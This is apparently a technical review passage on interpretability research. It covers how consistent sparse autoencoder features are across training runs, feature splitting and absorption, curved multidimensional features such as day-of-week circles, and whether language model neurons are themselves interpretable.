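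As a group, the unstable directions occupied nearly the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial activations in 32 dimensions to show how this can happen. Eighty features had their own random directions, while another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. An SAE can divide up a plane in many ways, and each run did so differently. The same process could explain the unstable latents in GPT-2, though the experiment doesn't show that it does.

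### Can training make the runs agree?

Training on more data makes the features from different runs more alike, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good as the reference's. After 50 million tokens, 29% of latents matched closely. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of the latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

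The design of the SAE also matters, as their results for GPT-2 show:

| SAE | Active per token | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 12% |

The L1 penalty gave the most repeatable dictionaries but the least accurate reconstructions. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, and less agreement in larger dictionaries and in those with more active latents.

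Another option is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often. After a little more training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

Song and colleagues argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about how consistent features are across training runs. In their experiments on language models, matched latents in TopK SAEs had an average similarity of about 0.80. This average isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of latents that pass a threshold. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest 0.3, the average would be 0.80 even though a quarter of the latents had no real match.

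Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem about when two dictionaries must agree. If both reconstruct the same activations perfectly with at most *k* latents at a time, and no two combinations of *k* latents in either dictionary give the same activation, then with enough suitably varied examples the dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. The theorem assumes *k* times as many examples as the square of the number of ways to choose *k* latents, which is 940,800 for a test with 16 artificial features, three of them present at a time. In that test, a TopK SAE trained on only 50,000 examples reached an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for an SAE with an L1 penalty. But for a dictionary with thousands of latents, the theorem would need more examples than anyone could collect, and it assumes perfect reconstruction, which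 real dictionaries never achieve.

TopK gave better results than the L1 penalty in this test, but in GPT-2 its dictionaries were less repeatable than those trained with the L1 penalty. The difference may be because Song and colleagues set *k* to the true number of features present, which nobody knows for a real model.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute part of the disagreement to the encoder. As in the earlier example with three directions in a plane, an encoder can get the strengths wrong even when the directions are right. Training then adjusts the directions to fit the wrong strengths. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a search for the best strengths for each activation under an L1 penalty, much as Olshausen and Field's method did. It then recalculates the strengths of the selected latents without the penalty, to undo shrinkage, and updates the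 directions. Training also penalizes nearly identical directions among latents that are active together.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two small language models and two image models. Between runs, the directions of matched latents had an average similarity of 0.84, and their activation strengths had an average correlation of 0.78. These were 18% and 36% higher than the averages for the other designs, but only 2% and 13% higher than the best competitor on each measure. ConSDL therefore mainly made matched latents more similar in when and how strongly they activate. It didn't make individual latents better at detecting concepts in the language models, and it takes more compute to train than an SAE. Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

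In their tests on artificial activations, dictionaries that agreed more between runs also tended to match the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement is useful evidence, but it can mislead. Removing the penalty on similar directions raised the average similarity between runs on Pythia-160M from 0.81 to 0.84, but more than 3,000 of the 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. A dictionary that just copied the numbers in each activation would agree perfectly across runs. Training can also lead every run to make the same mistake.

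### Feature splitting

Dictionaries of different sizes can divide the same concept differently. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, two in the middle one, and eleven in the largest. The largest dictionary has latents for individual places in the city, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. This is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows.

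After a split, there may be no single latent that detects the broad concept well, but a reader can still check whether any of the narrower latents is active. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a harmless split in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, which has one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. Dictionaries with fewer active latents had more splits.

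### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad latent remains in the dictionary but misses some cases. Chanin and colleagues studied it by giving Gemma 2 2B a list of words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation on the new word, trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to each probe.

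One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". The probe still classified "short" as starting with S, so the activation must have contained information about the word's first letter.

A latent for the word "short" turned out to have absorbed the broader "starts with S" feature. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main latent's, but it was about five times as strongly active, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction and repeated the experiment, the effect almost vanished.

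Training encourages this because "short" always starts with S. Keeping the two features separate takes two active latents. If the "short" latent includes the "starts with S" direction, it can reconstruct the activation equally well while the "starts with S" latent stays inactive. A similar pressure merges "red" and "square", but here the narrow feature never occurs without the broad one.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then made one feature, present 5% of the time, occur only alongside another present 25% of the time. The latent for the more common feature was inactive whenever both were present, so it missed a fifth of that feature's occurrences.

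Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The test probably missed some cases, because it counted absorption only when the broad latent was completely inactive and a single other latent had a much larger effect than the rest. Matryoshka training reduces absorption.

Dorrell tested a related prediction, that an optimal dictionary never has a latent that is active only when another one is. Among about 3,700 latents for GPT-2 Small, no pair broke the predicted conditions on text like the training data, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words was active so widely on French text that a grammatical latent was never active without it. So whether one latent appears to be a special case of another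 can depend on the text.

Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason that runs learn different features. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption gets worse with longer training and fewer active latents, but both changes made their runs share more features. Two runs can therefore share most of their features and still miss many of the same cases.

### Choosing the number of active latents

An SAE with the wrong L0 can also mix up features that have no such hierarchy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from five perpendicular features, with two present on average. An SAE that could use two latents on average learned the features perfectly. They then started a second SAE with the correct directions but allowed it only 1.8 latents on average, and training moved its latents away from those directions. One feature tended to occur with each of the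 other four, and the latents for those four each gained some of that feature's direction.

When the researchers made that feature tend *not* to occur with the others, the latents for the other features gained a negative component of its direction instead. In a language model, this could give a latent for French poetry a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter direction.

Mixing lowers reconstruction error because a latent can partly make up for another that the sparsity limit keeps inactive. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Someone who compared the two by accuracy at the same sparsity, the usual way to compare SAE designs, would reject the correct dictionary. An SAE allowed 18 active latents also mixed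 features, but many of its latents were still correct.

Mixed latents tend to have overlapping directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 by measuring the average overlap between pairs of latents, ignoring its sign. In the artificial tests, the overlap was lowest at the true L0. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing also worked best at roughly that L0. The open dictionaries for Gemma 3 and Qwen described earlier use only 10 to 160 active latents, although the best number may differ for those models. Even a single model may not have one best L0, because at an L0 of 750, some latents in a Gemma dictionary seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

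Agreement between runs is a poor guide to choosing the number of active latents. In both Pythia and GPT-2, agreement was higher with fewer active latents. If those dictionaries already had too few active latents, the setting with the highest agreement would also mix features the most.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues argue that one fixed set of features, which they call atoms, could underlie all these different dictionaries. They start from an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis:

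f(x) = z₁(x)·a₁ + z₂(x)·a₂ + … + z_M(x)·a_M

Here f(x) is the model's activation for input x, the a's are the directions of M atoms, and the z's are their strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. Peng and colleagues call K the description length. It is a number of entries, whereas Ayonrinde and colleagues' measure of the same name is in bits.

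They make two further assumptions. One is that the directions are distinct enough: for any list of weights v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

‖v₁·a₁ + … + v_M·a_M‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero. This means that two different combinations of K atoms can't produce the same activation. If they did, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K atoms with a length of zero. The other assumption is that the inputs are rich. Every set of K atoms has to occur together somewhere, with strengths that vary freely enough that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all.

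The first theorem compares the atoms with any rival dictionary that also reconstructs every activation exactly and whose directions are distinct in the same sense. No rival can have a description length below K. A rival with fewer than M entries must have a description length of at least 2K. For example, with a million atoms and a K of 100, a rival with 999,999 entries would need at least 200 of them for some inputs. A rival with exactly M entries and a description length of K must be the same dictionary in a different order. Peng and colleagues provide computer-checked versions of their proofs.

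The earlier example, in which one "red square" latent replaced two others, is consistent with the theorem because both features always had the same strength. If their strengths vary separately, one direction can't represent both a bright red, vaguely square object and a dull red, perfectly square one. The richness assumption guarantees this variation, but it also requires every set of K atoms to occur together, which is unrealistic because no object is both red all over and blue all over.

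Real SAEs have fewer entries than a model has atoms, and they leave some error. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every atom except the m most common. The theorem applies to a dictionary with m entries and the correct K, whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Such a dictionary recovers every atom for which

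pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. The theorem also requires that no atom always appears with another, since an SAE couldn't separate them.

A larger dictionary has a smaller T(m), so it recovers rarer atoms, but the number of atoms it is guaranteed to recover grows slowly with its size. If the *i*th atom's frequency is proportional to 1/*i*², a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

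A third theorem covers families in which a broad atom is present whenever either of two narrower ones is. For each of the three atoms, a large enough dictionary will have a latent that is active on the same inputs, though its direction may differ from the atom's. This differs from Dorrell's result about "dog" and "labrador" latents because Dorrell studied an L1 penalty, which always rewards merging the two. Peng and colleagues only limit the number of active latents, and they assume that the limit is high enough for every atom present.

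### Testing the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on the text-embedding models Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from 90 million texts and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will persist in all larger ones. The figure of about 70% given earlier for dictionaries of 4,096 latents was 73% for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model. When the researchers compared the latents' activity instead of their directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

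It also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share latents for atoms common in both. Peng and colleagues divided the training data in several ways, such as separating datasets built from Wikipedia from the rest. Pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 latents shared 26 to 59% of their directions. Principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, overlapped by at most 15% and usually by close to zero. Similarities between the datasets therefore don't fully explain the overlap between the SAEs.

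The third prediction is that broad latents lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. The table groups words by their first two letters and shows the share of each group that activated the Gemini model's latent for words starting with "a".

| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

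The smallest dictionary has one broad latent for the whole family. The middle one has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each with some of the "a" direction mixed in, and its broad latent doesn't activate on most of those words. Peng and colleagues call these mixed latents molecules. The largest dictionary has both the broad latent and the narrow ones.

This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had a higher L0, so too low an L0 may be the main cause of splitting. The researchers think this also explains the cluster of San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. If each of those latents combines a shared component for the city with other components, a dictionary with a higher L0 should separate out the shared one. They didn't test this on Claude.

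### Does the theory fit the disagreement between runs?

The theory predicts only that two runs will both find the common atoms, not that they will find the same dictionary. The number of shared latents can therefore grow even as they become a smaller fraction of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of the Pythia dictionary was shared, or about 14,000 latents, compared with 30% of the Llama dictionary, or about 39,000, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. Stable latents in GPT-2 were also active more than twice as often as unstable ones, as the theory suggests. But Paulo and Belrose also found many unmatched latents that were active more often than the shared ones, which is harder to explain.

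The matching threshold of 0.7 may also make the dictionaries look more alike than they are in practice. Two directions with this similarity are about 46 degrees apart, which is much closer than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions but still allows large differences. The "a" latent in the 2,048-latent dictionary misses most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", yet it counts as a match because it points in almost the same direction as the "a" latent in the largest dictionary. Persistent directions are therefore weaker evidence about coverage than persistent activity, which was somewhat less common.

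The tests also differ from Paulo and Belrose's experiment, which varied only the seed. The tests varied the dictionary's size or its training data, and they used vectors that summarise whole texts. A language model's residual stream has a separate activation for each token, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory there next.

Some of the disagreement may come from features that break the theory's assumptions. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial example, 20 features lie in one plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the atoms are not distinct enough for the theorems to apply, and different runs can divide the plane differently without any of them being wrong. If a language model stores many concepts this way, better training may never make the runs agree on individual latents.

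## What if a concept is not a single direction?

If a model stores a concept in a plane or along a curve, an SAE needs several latents to represent it, because each latent has only one direction. The days of the week are the best-studied case. In several language models, the average activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday.

### When a circle counts as one feature

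Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, worked out when such a circle is a single feature rather than two ordinary ones. They define a *d*-dimensional feature as a function that assigns *d* numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides its numbers into two groups, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

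- The groups are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The inputs fall into two separate sets, and b is zero throughout one of them. Breeds of dog would meet this condition if each had its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts, a and b, that are independent or where b is zero for many inputs. When the days of the week lie on a circle, a day's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the two aren't independent. A straight line passes through at most two of the seven days, so b can't be zero for many of them. Real features rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each feature came.

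To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups for GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. In each of these groups, the days, months or years lay in the right order around a circle.

### Do models compute with the circle?

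Engels and colleagues then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation on "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the problems. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a problem about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

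They concluded in 2024 that the circles were the basic unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B instead uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the intermediate result from month problems into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. The circle therefore seems to hold the starting month and later the answer, but not to perform the addition. This is compatible with the 2024 experiment, since changing the starting day would change the answer either way.

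It is also unclear whether the circle is continuous. In a July 2024 note, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, Olah suggested checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had found some evidence of this in Mistral 7B, where the phrase "very late" moved a day's activation towards the next day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported that moving an activation along the curve changed the model's output smoothly.

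Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested both findings in *Spokes, not a Ring* and favor seven separate states arranged in a circle. In Llama 3.1 8B, stating a clock time moved the representation of a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large change outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. The output changed smoothly only when they intervened near the end of the model. When they intervened at layer 2, it changed little near each day and quickly in between.

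Days are discrete, so other circles and curves may behave differently. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model's activations represent the number of characters since the last line break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variation. Replacing only the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed the model's prediction of whether to break the line.

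### Eight points on a circle

Suppose a concept has eight equally common values, which the model stores as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 around zero. An SAE could use four latents that point right, up, left and down. The point at 45 degrees is then 0.71 times "right" plus 0.71 times "up". Or it could use eight latents, one for each point. Both dictionaries rebuild every point perfectly.

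The table assumes that the latents are inactive on all other text and that each F1 score uses the best threshold.

| | Four shared latents | Eight local latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active per point | 1.5 on average | 1 |
| Average L1 penalty | 1.21λ | λ |
| Best latent's F1 for "anywhere on the circle" | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Best latent's F1 for one particular point | 1 for four points, 0.5 for the other four | 1 for every point |

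Both kinds of sparsity penalty favor the eight local latents. If the concept is a continuous circle, adding more latents keeps reducing the error, so there is no natural point at which to stop. With one latent active at a time, eight evenly spaced latents leave about 5% of the circle's variance unexplained, and 16 leave about 1.3%.

The number of latents is therefore a poor estimate of the number of concepts. This circle is one concept with two coordinates, but counting latents would give four, eight or 16. The coverage score also depends on how the list describes the concept. With eight local latents, the score is perfect if the list contains all eight values, but only 0.22 if it contains just the general concept.

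The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same problem. The character count is one concept with 150 values, but Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for it in a dictionary of 10 million. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and blending them approximated the averages for all 150 counts well.

### What SAEs do with curves in language models

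*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) gives a general account of these cases. It models an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which here are smooth curves or surfaces. An ordinary feature is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray.

Suppose a manifold occupies *k* dimensions. An SAE captures it if one fixed set S of at most *k* latents can rebuild every point x on it to within a small error ε:

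‖x − Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, where the sum covers only the latents in S

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised method for choosing strengths will capture the manifold if some *k* latents span its dimensions, the reconstruction error is low, and no two directions in the dictionary overlap by 1/(2*k* − 1) or more. For a circle, *k* is 2, so the limit is ⅓. Eight local latents on a circle exceed this limit, since neighbours overlap by 0.71. A trained encoder may do worse than the idealised method.

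An SAE can fail to capture a manifold in two ways. In shattering, separate latents cover separate regions, as the eight local latents do. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group of them is enough to represent the manifold. To see when each occurs, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activations from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs on them. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. Fewer led to shattering, and many more led to dilution.

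They then trained five SAE designs on the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts such as temperature, color and year, they picked latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Accuracy kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. For years, most SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. These SAEs therefore represented a year as a combination of latents that didn't follow the shape of the curve.

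It is also hard to find which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took the three best latents for each of three concepts (colors, days and temperature) and tried to recover the groups without labels. Grouping the latents by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the concepts. Measures of which latents tend to be active together, or tend not to be, did better. The test was small. The researchers consider grouping latents after training a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

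### Each design suits some arrangements

The SAE's activation rule also limits which concepts a single latent can detect. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits from the encoders. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can exactly detect only concepts that such a boundary separates from everything else. If three concepts lie in a row, no flat boundary separates the middle one from both others. A TopK latent is active only if its value is among the k largest, so the region where it is active can have a more flexible shape. However, TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and that each needs the same number of latents.

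Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that identified a cluster with an F1 score of 1 if a flat boundary could separate it from the others, but no latent scored above 0.5 on a cluster that couldn't be separated this way. Another test used five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

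Their own design, SpaDE, activates latents according to the distance between the activation and a set of learned points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. But it can learn latents that are too specialised, and it has its own bias because it assumes that distance separates concepts. The experiments also used concepts that exclude one another, whereas a sentence can be French, polite and about Tuesday at once. The experiments are good evidence that different designs miss different concepts, but they don't show how many real concepts each design misses.

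### Curves could use up a large dictionary

In the simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one very common curved feature took up most of a large dictionary. Their theory predicts when this can happen. It assumes that the loss for a manifold falls in proportion to *n*^(−β), where *n* is the number of latents assigned to the manifold. The exponent α, from the scaling law described earlier, sets how quickly feature frequencies fall.

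The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If β is larger than α, additional latents on the same manifold soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller and every feature is a manifold of this kind, the number of features found by a dictionary of N latents grows only as

N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.6 times as many features. Nobody knows either exponent for a real model. If many latents crowd onto one simple curve, neighbouring latents should have almost identical directions, so measuring how similar each latent is to its nearest neighbour is a partial check for crowding.

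### Dictionaries of blocks

Another remedy is to change what a dictionary entry is. In a block-sparse dictionary, each entry is a block of a few directions:

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G·D_G

Here D_g is a set of *b* directions and z_g is a list of *b* strengths, which may be negative. The featurizer keeps the *k* blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖ and sets the rest to zero. A two-dimensional block can represent the whole circle of eight points. The length of z_g gives the strength of the concept, and its angle gives the value.

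On artificial manifolds, the three versions in *Structuring Sparsity* reproduced 93 to 97% of each feature's variance with a single block, while the best latent of a TopK SAE reproduced about 53%. In the image model InceptionV1, one block covered curves of every orientation. Individual neurons and SAE latents each covered only a narrow range of angles.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the method independently on 64 straight and 64 curved artificial features. Blocks explained 77% of the variance, compared with 36% for single SAE latents and 59 to 65% for SAE latents grouped after training using the better grouping method. But some curved features still split between two blocks, and some blocks held up to three unrelated straight features. Using blocks of different sizes should have helped with the second problem, but every attempt to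 train them together failed. The evidence from real activations comes mainly from image models, so we don't yet know how much blocks would improve coverage of a language model's concepts.

### When a single direction is enough

A single direction may be enough for many concepts. Olah points out that each point on a manifold defines a direction with a fixed meaning, so a person who wants to detect "Tuesday" can use Tuesday's direction whether or not it belongs to a circle. If Gupta and colleagues are right about the days of the week, seven latents also describe their circle better than a continuous curve does.

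Even the general concept may have its own direction. Engels and colleagues found that the circles in the GPT-2 groups usually lay on something like a cone, with a shared direction that measured intensity. A latent along that direction could be active on all seven days of the week, unlike any latent in the eight-point example, where the circle was centred on zero. Engels and colleagues also found few interpretable multi-dimensional features, but they couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them, so this is only weak support for single directions.

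### Scoring a concept spread over several latents

A coverage test can score presence and value separately for these concepts. For "day of the week", presence is whether the text mentions a day, and value is which day it mentions. An F1 score measures how well a small group of latents detects presence. To measure value, researchers can add latents one at a time, as Bhalla and colleagues did, and report how many it takes to explain a fixed share of the concept's variance. Jerpelea and Ananthram used 80% as their standard for blocks.

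In the eight-point example, each shared latent explains 25% of the variance and each local latent explains 12.5%. Reaching 80% therefore takes four shared latents, seven local latents or one block. All three dictionaries cover the concept, and each time it counts as one concept, but they differ in how much the reader has to examine.

As with any combined coverage score, researchers should test the chosen latents on new examples. For a continuous concept such as the character count, these should include new values. For example, if a group of latents was chosen using counts of 40 and 50, testing it at 45 shows whether it follows the curve or only matches the examples used to choose it.

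## Are the model's own neurons a better dictionary?

Every MLP layer already contains something like a feature dictionary. Each neuron has a fixed output vector w, and on each token the layer adds this sum to the residual stream:

MLP output = a₁·w₁ + a₂·w₂ + … + aₙ·wₙ

Here aᵢ is how strongly neuron i fires, which can be negative. The formula resembles the one for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it is exact (some models also add a constant) and needs no extra training. It therefore avoids both reconstruction error and the disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds. These advantages are useful only if people can work out what each neuron stands for, and until recently most researchers thought they couldn't.

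### The earlier case against neurons

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their Claude 3 Sonnet latents were copies of neurons. The MLP layers in the first half of the model write to the residual stream the SAEs were trained on, so a latent could track a single neuron. They calculated the correlation between each latent in a random sample from the 1-million-latent dictionary and every neuron in those earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also looked at the text that activated some of the best-matching neurons and found that it had almost nothing in common with the text that activated the corresponding latents.

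A low correlation between a latent and a neuron shows that they differ, but not which is easier to understand. Suppose a neuron fires equally on ten rare kinds of car, and a latent fires on only one of them. Their correlation would be about 0.32 (1/√10), even though a person could understand both.

Templeton and colleagues therefore compared interpretability directly. They inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random latents, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus name 100 of each and predict their activity on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents. The latents' names also fitted the text that activated them better than the names of neurons in the layer just before did. The comparison was fair in that the same model named the neurons and the latents by the same method, but naming units from the text that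 activates them may suit latents better than neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers also compare neurons with latents by building circuits, which are small sets of units that produce a particular behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong values to represent neurons. Those comparisons used the numbers in the MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' firing strengths, the a's in the formula above.

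They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The parents…", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". For each candidate circuit, they left its units unchanged, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also did the reverse to check that the preference disappeared without the circuit. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the numbers in the output vector.

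SAE latents still had a slight advantage, but it disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to a better method for estimating how much each unit affects the answer. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results, comparable to circuits of SAE latents. The SAE circuits could also include a unit for the reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret.

The sentences follow simple templates and the model chooses between only two verb forms, so other behaviors may need more neurons. In a second test, the model answered questions that required identifying a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the state, and steering them changed the answer.

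### Did superposition cause the tangle?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the original evidence for tangled neurons. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The usual explanation was that the network had too few neurons, which forced it to use superposition.

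Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements from later networks but kept its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the old architecture had overloaded the later layers, and that weak tools made them look even harder to interpret. In versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that smaller networks should mix more unrelated things.

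One well-known example of superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, which suggests that the network wasn't using the dog neurons to store the car feature.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new uses that each resemble an earlier one. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to fire on "diy" and then on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic.

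These experiments show that a network can learn clean neurons, but they used image classifiers, which are weak evidence about language models. For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits treat each neuron as two poles, one for positive firing and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

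Cammarata contrasts this with two results from 2023. Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Bills and colleagues found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standards for success all changed between these studies, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

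The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job and how weak a firing has to be before researchers ignore it. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats, and a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata warns against reading the number too precisely. The figure measures how easy the poles are to describe, and every pole could have a clear job even if many of the model's concepts had no pole.

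### How a gated neuron works

The neurons in most recent language models differ from the simple ones in older models, which is why their sign matters. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream x, called the gate (g·x) and the up value (u·x), and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

For large positive z, SiLU(z) is close to z. For negative z, it is slightly negative and never falls below about −0.28. The gate is open when g·x is positive and nearly closed when it is negative. These invented values show the four possible combinations of signs:

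| Gate (g·x) | Up value (u·x) | SiLU of the gate | Firing strength a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

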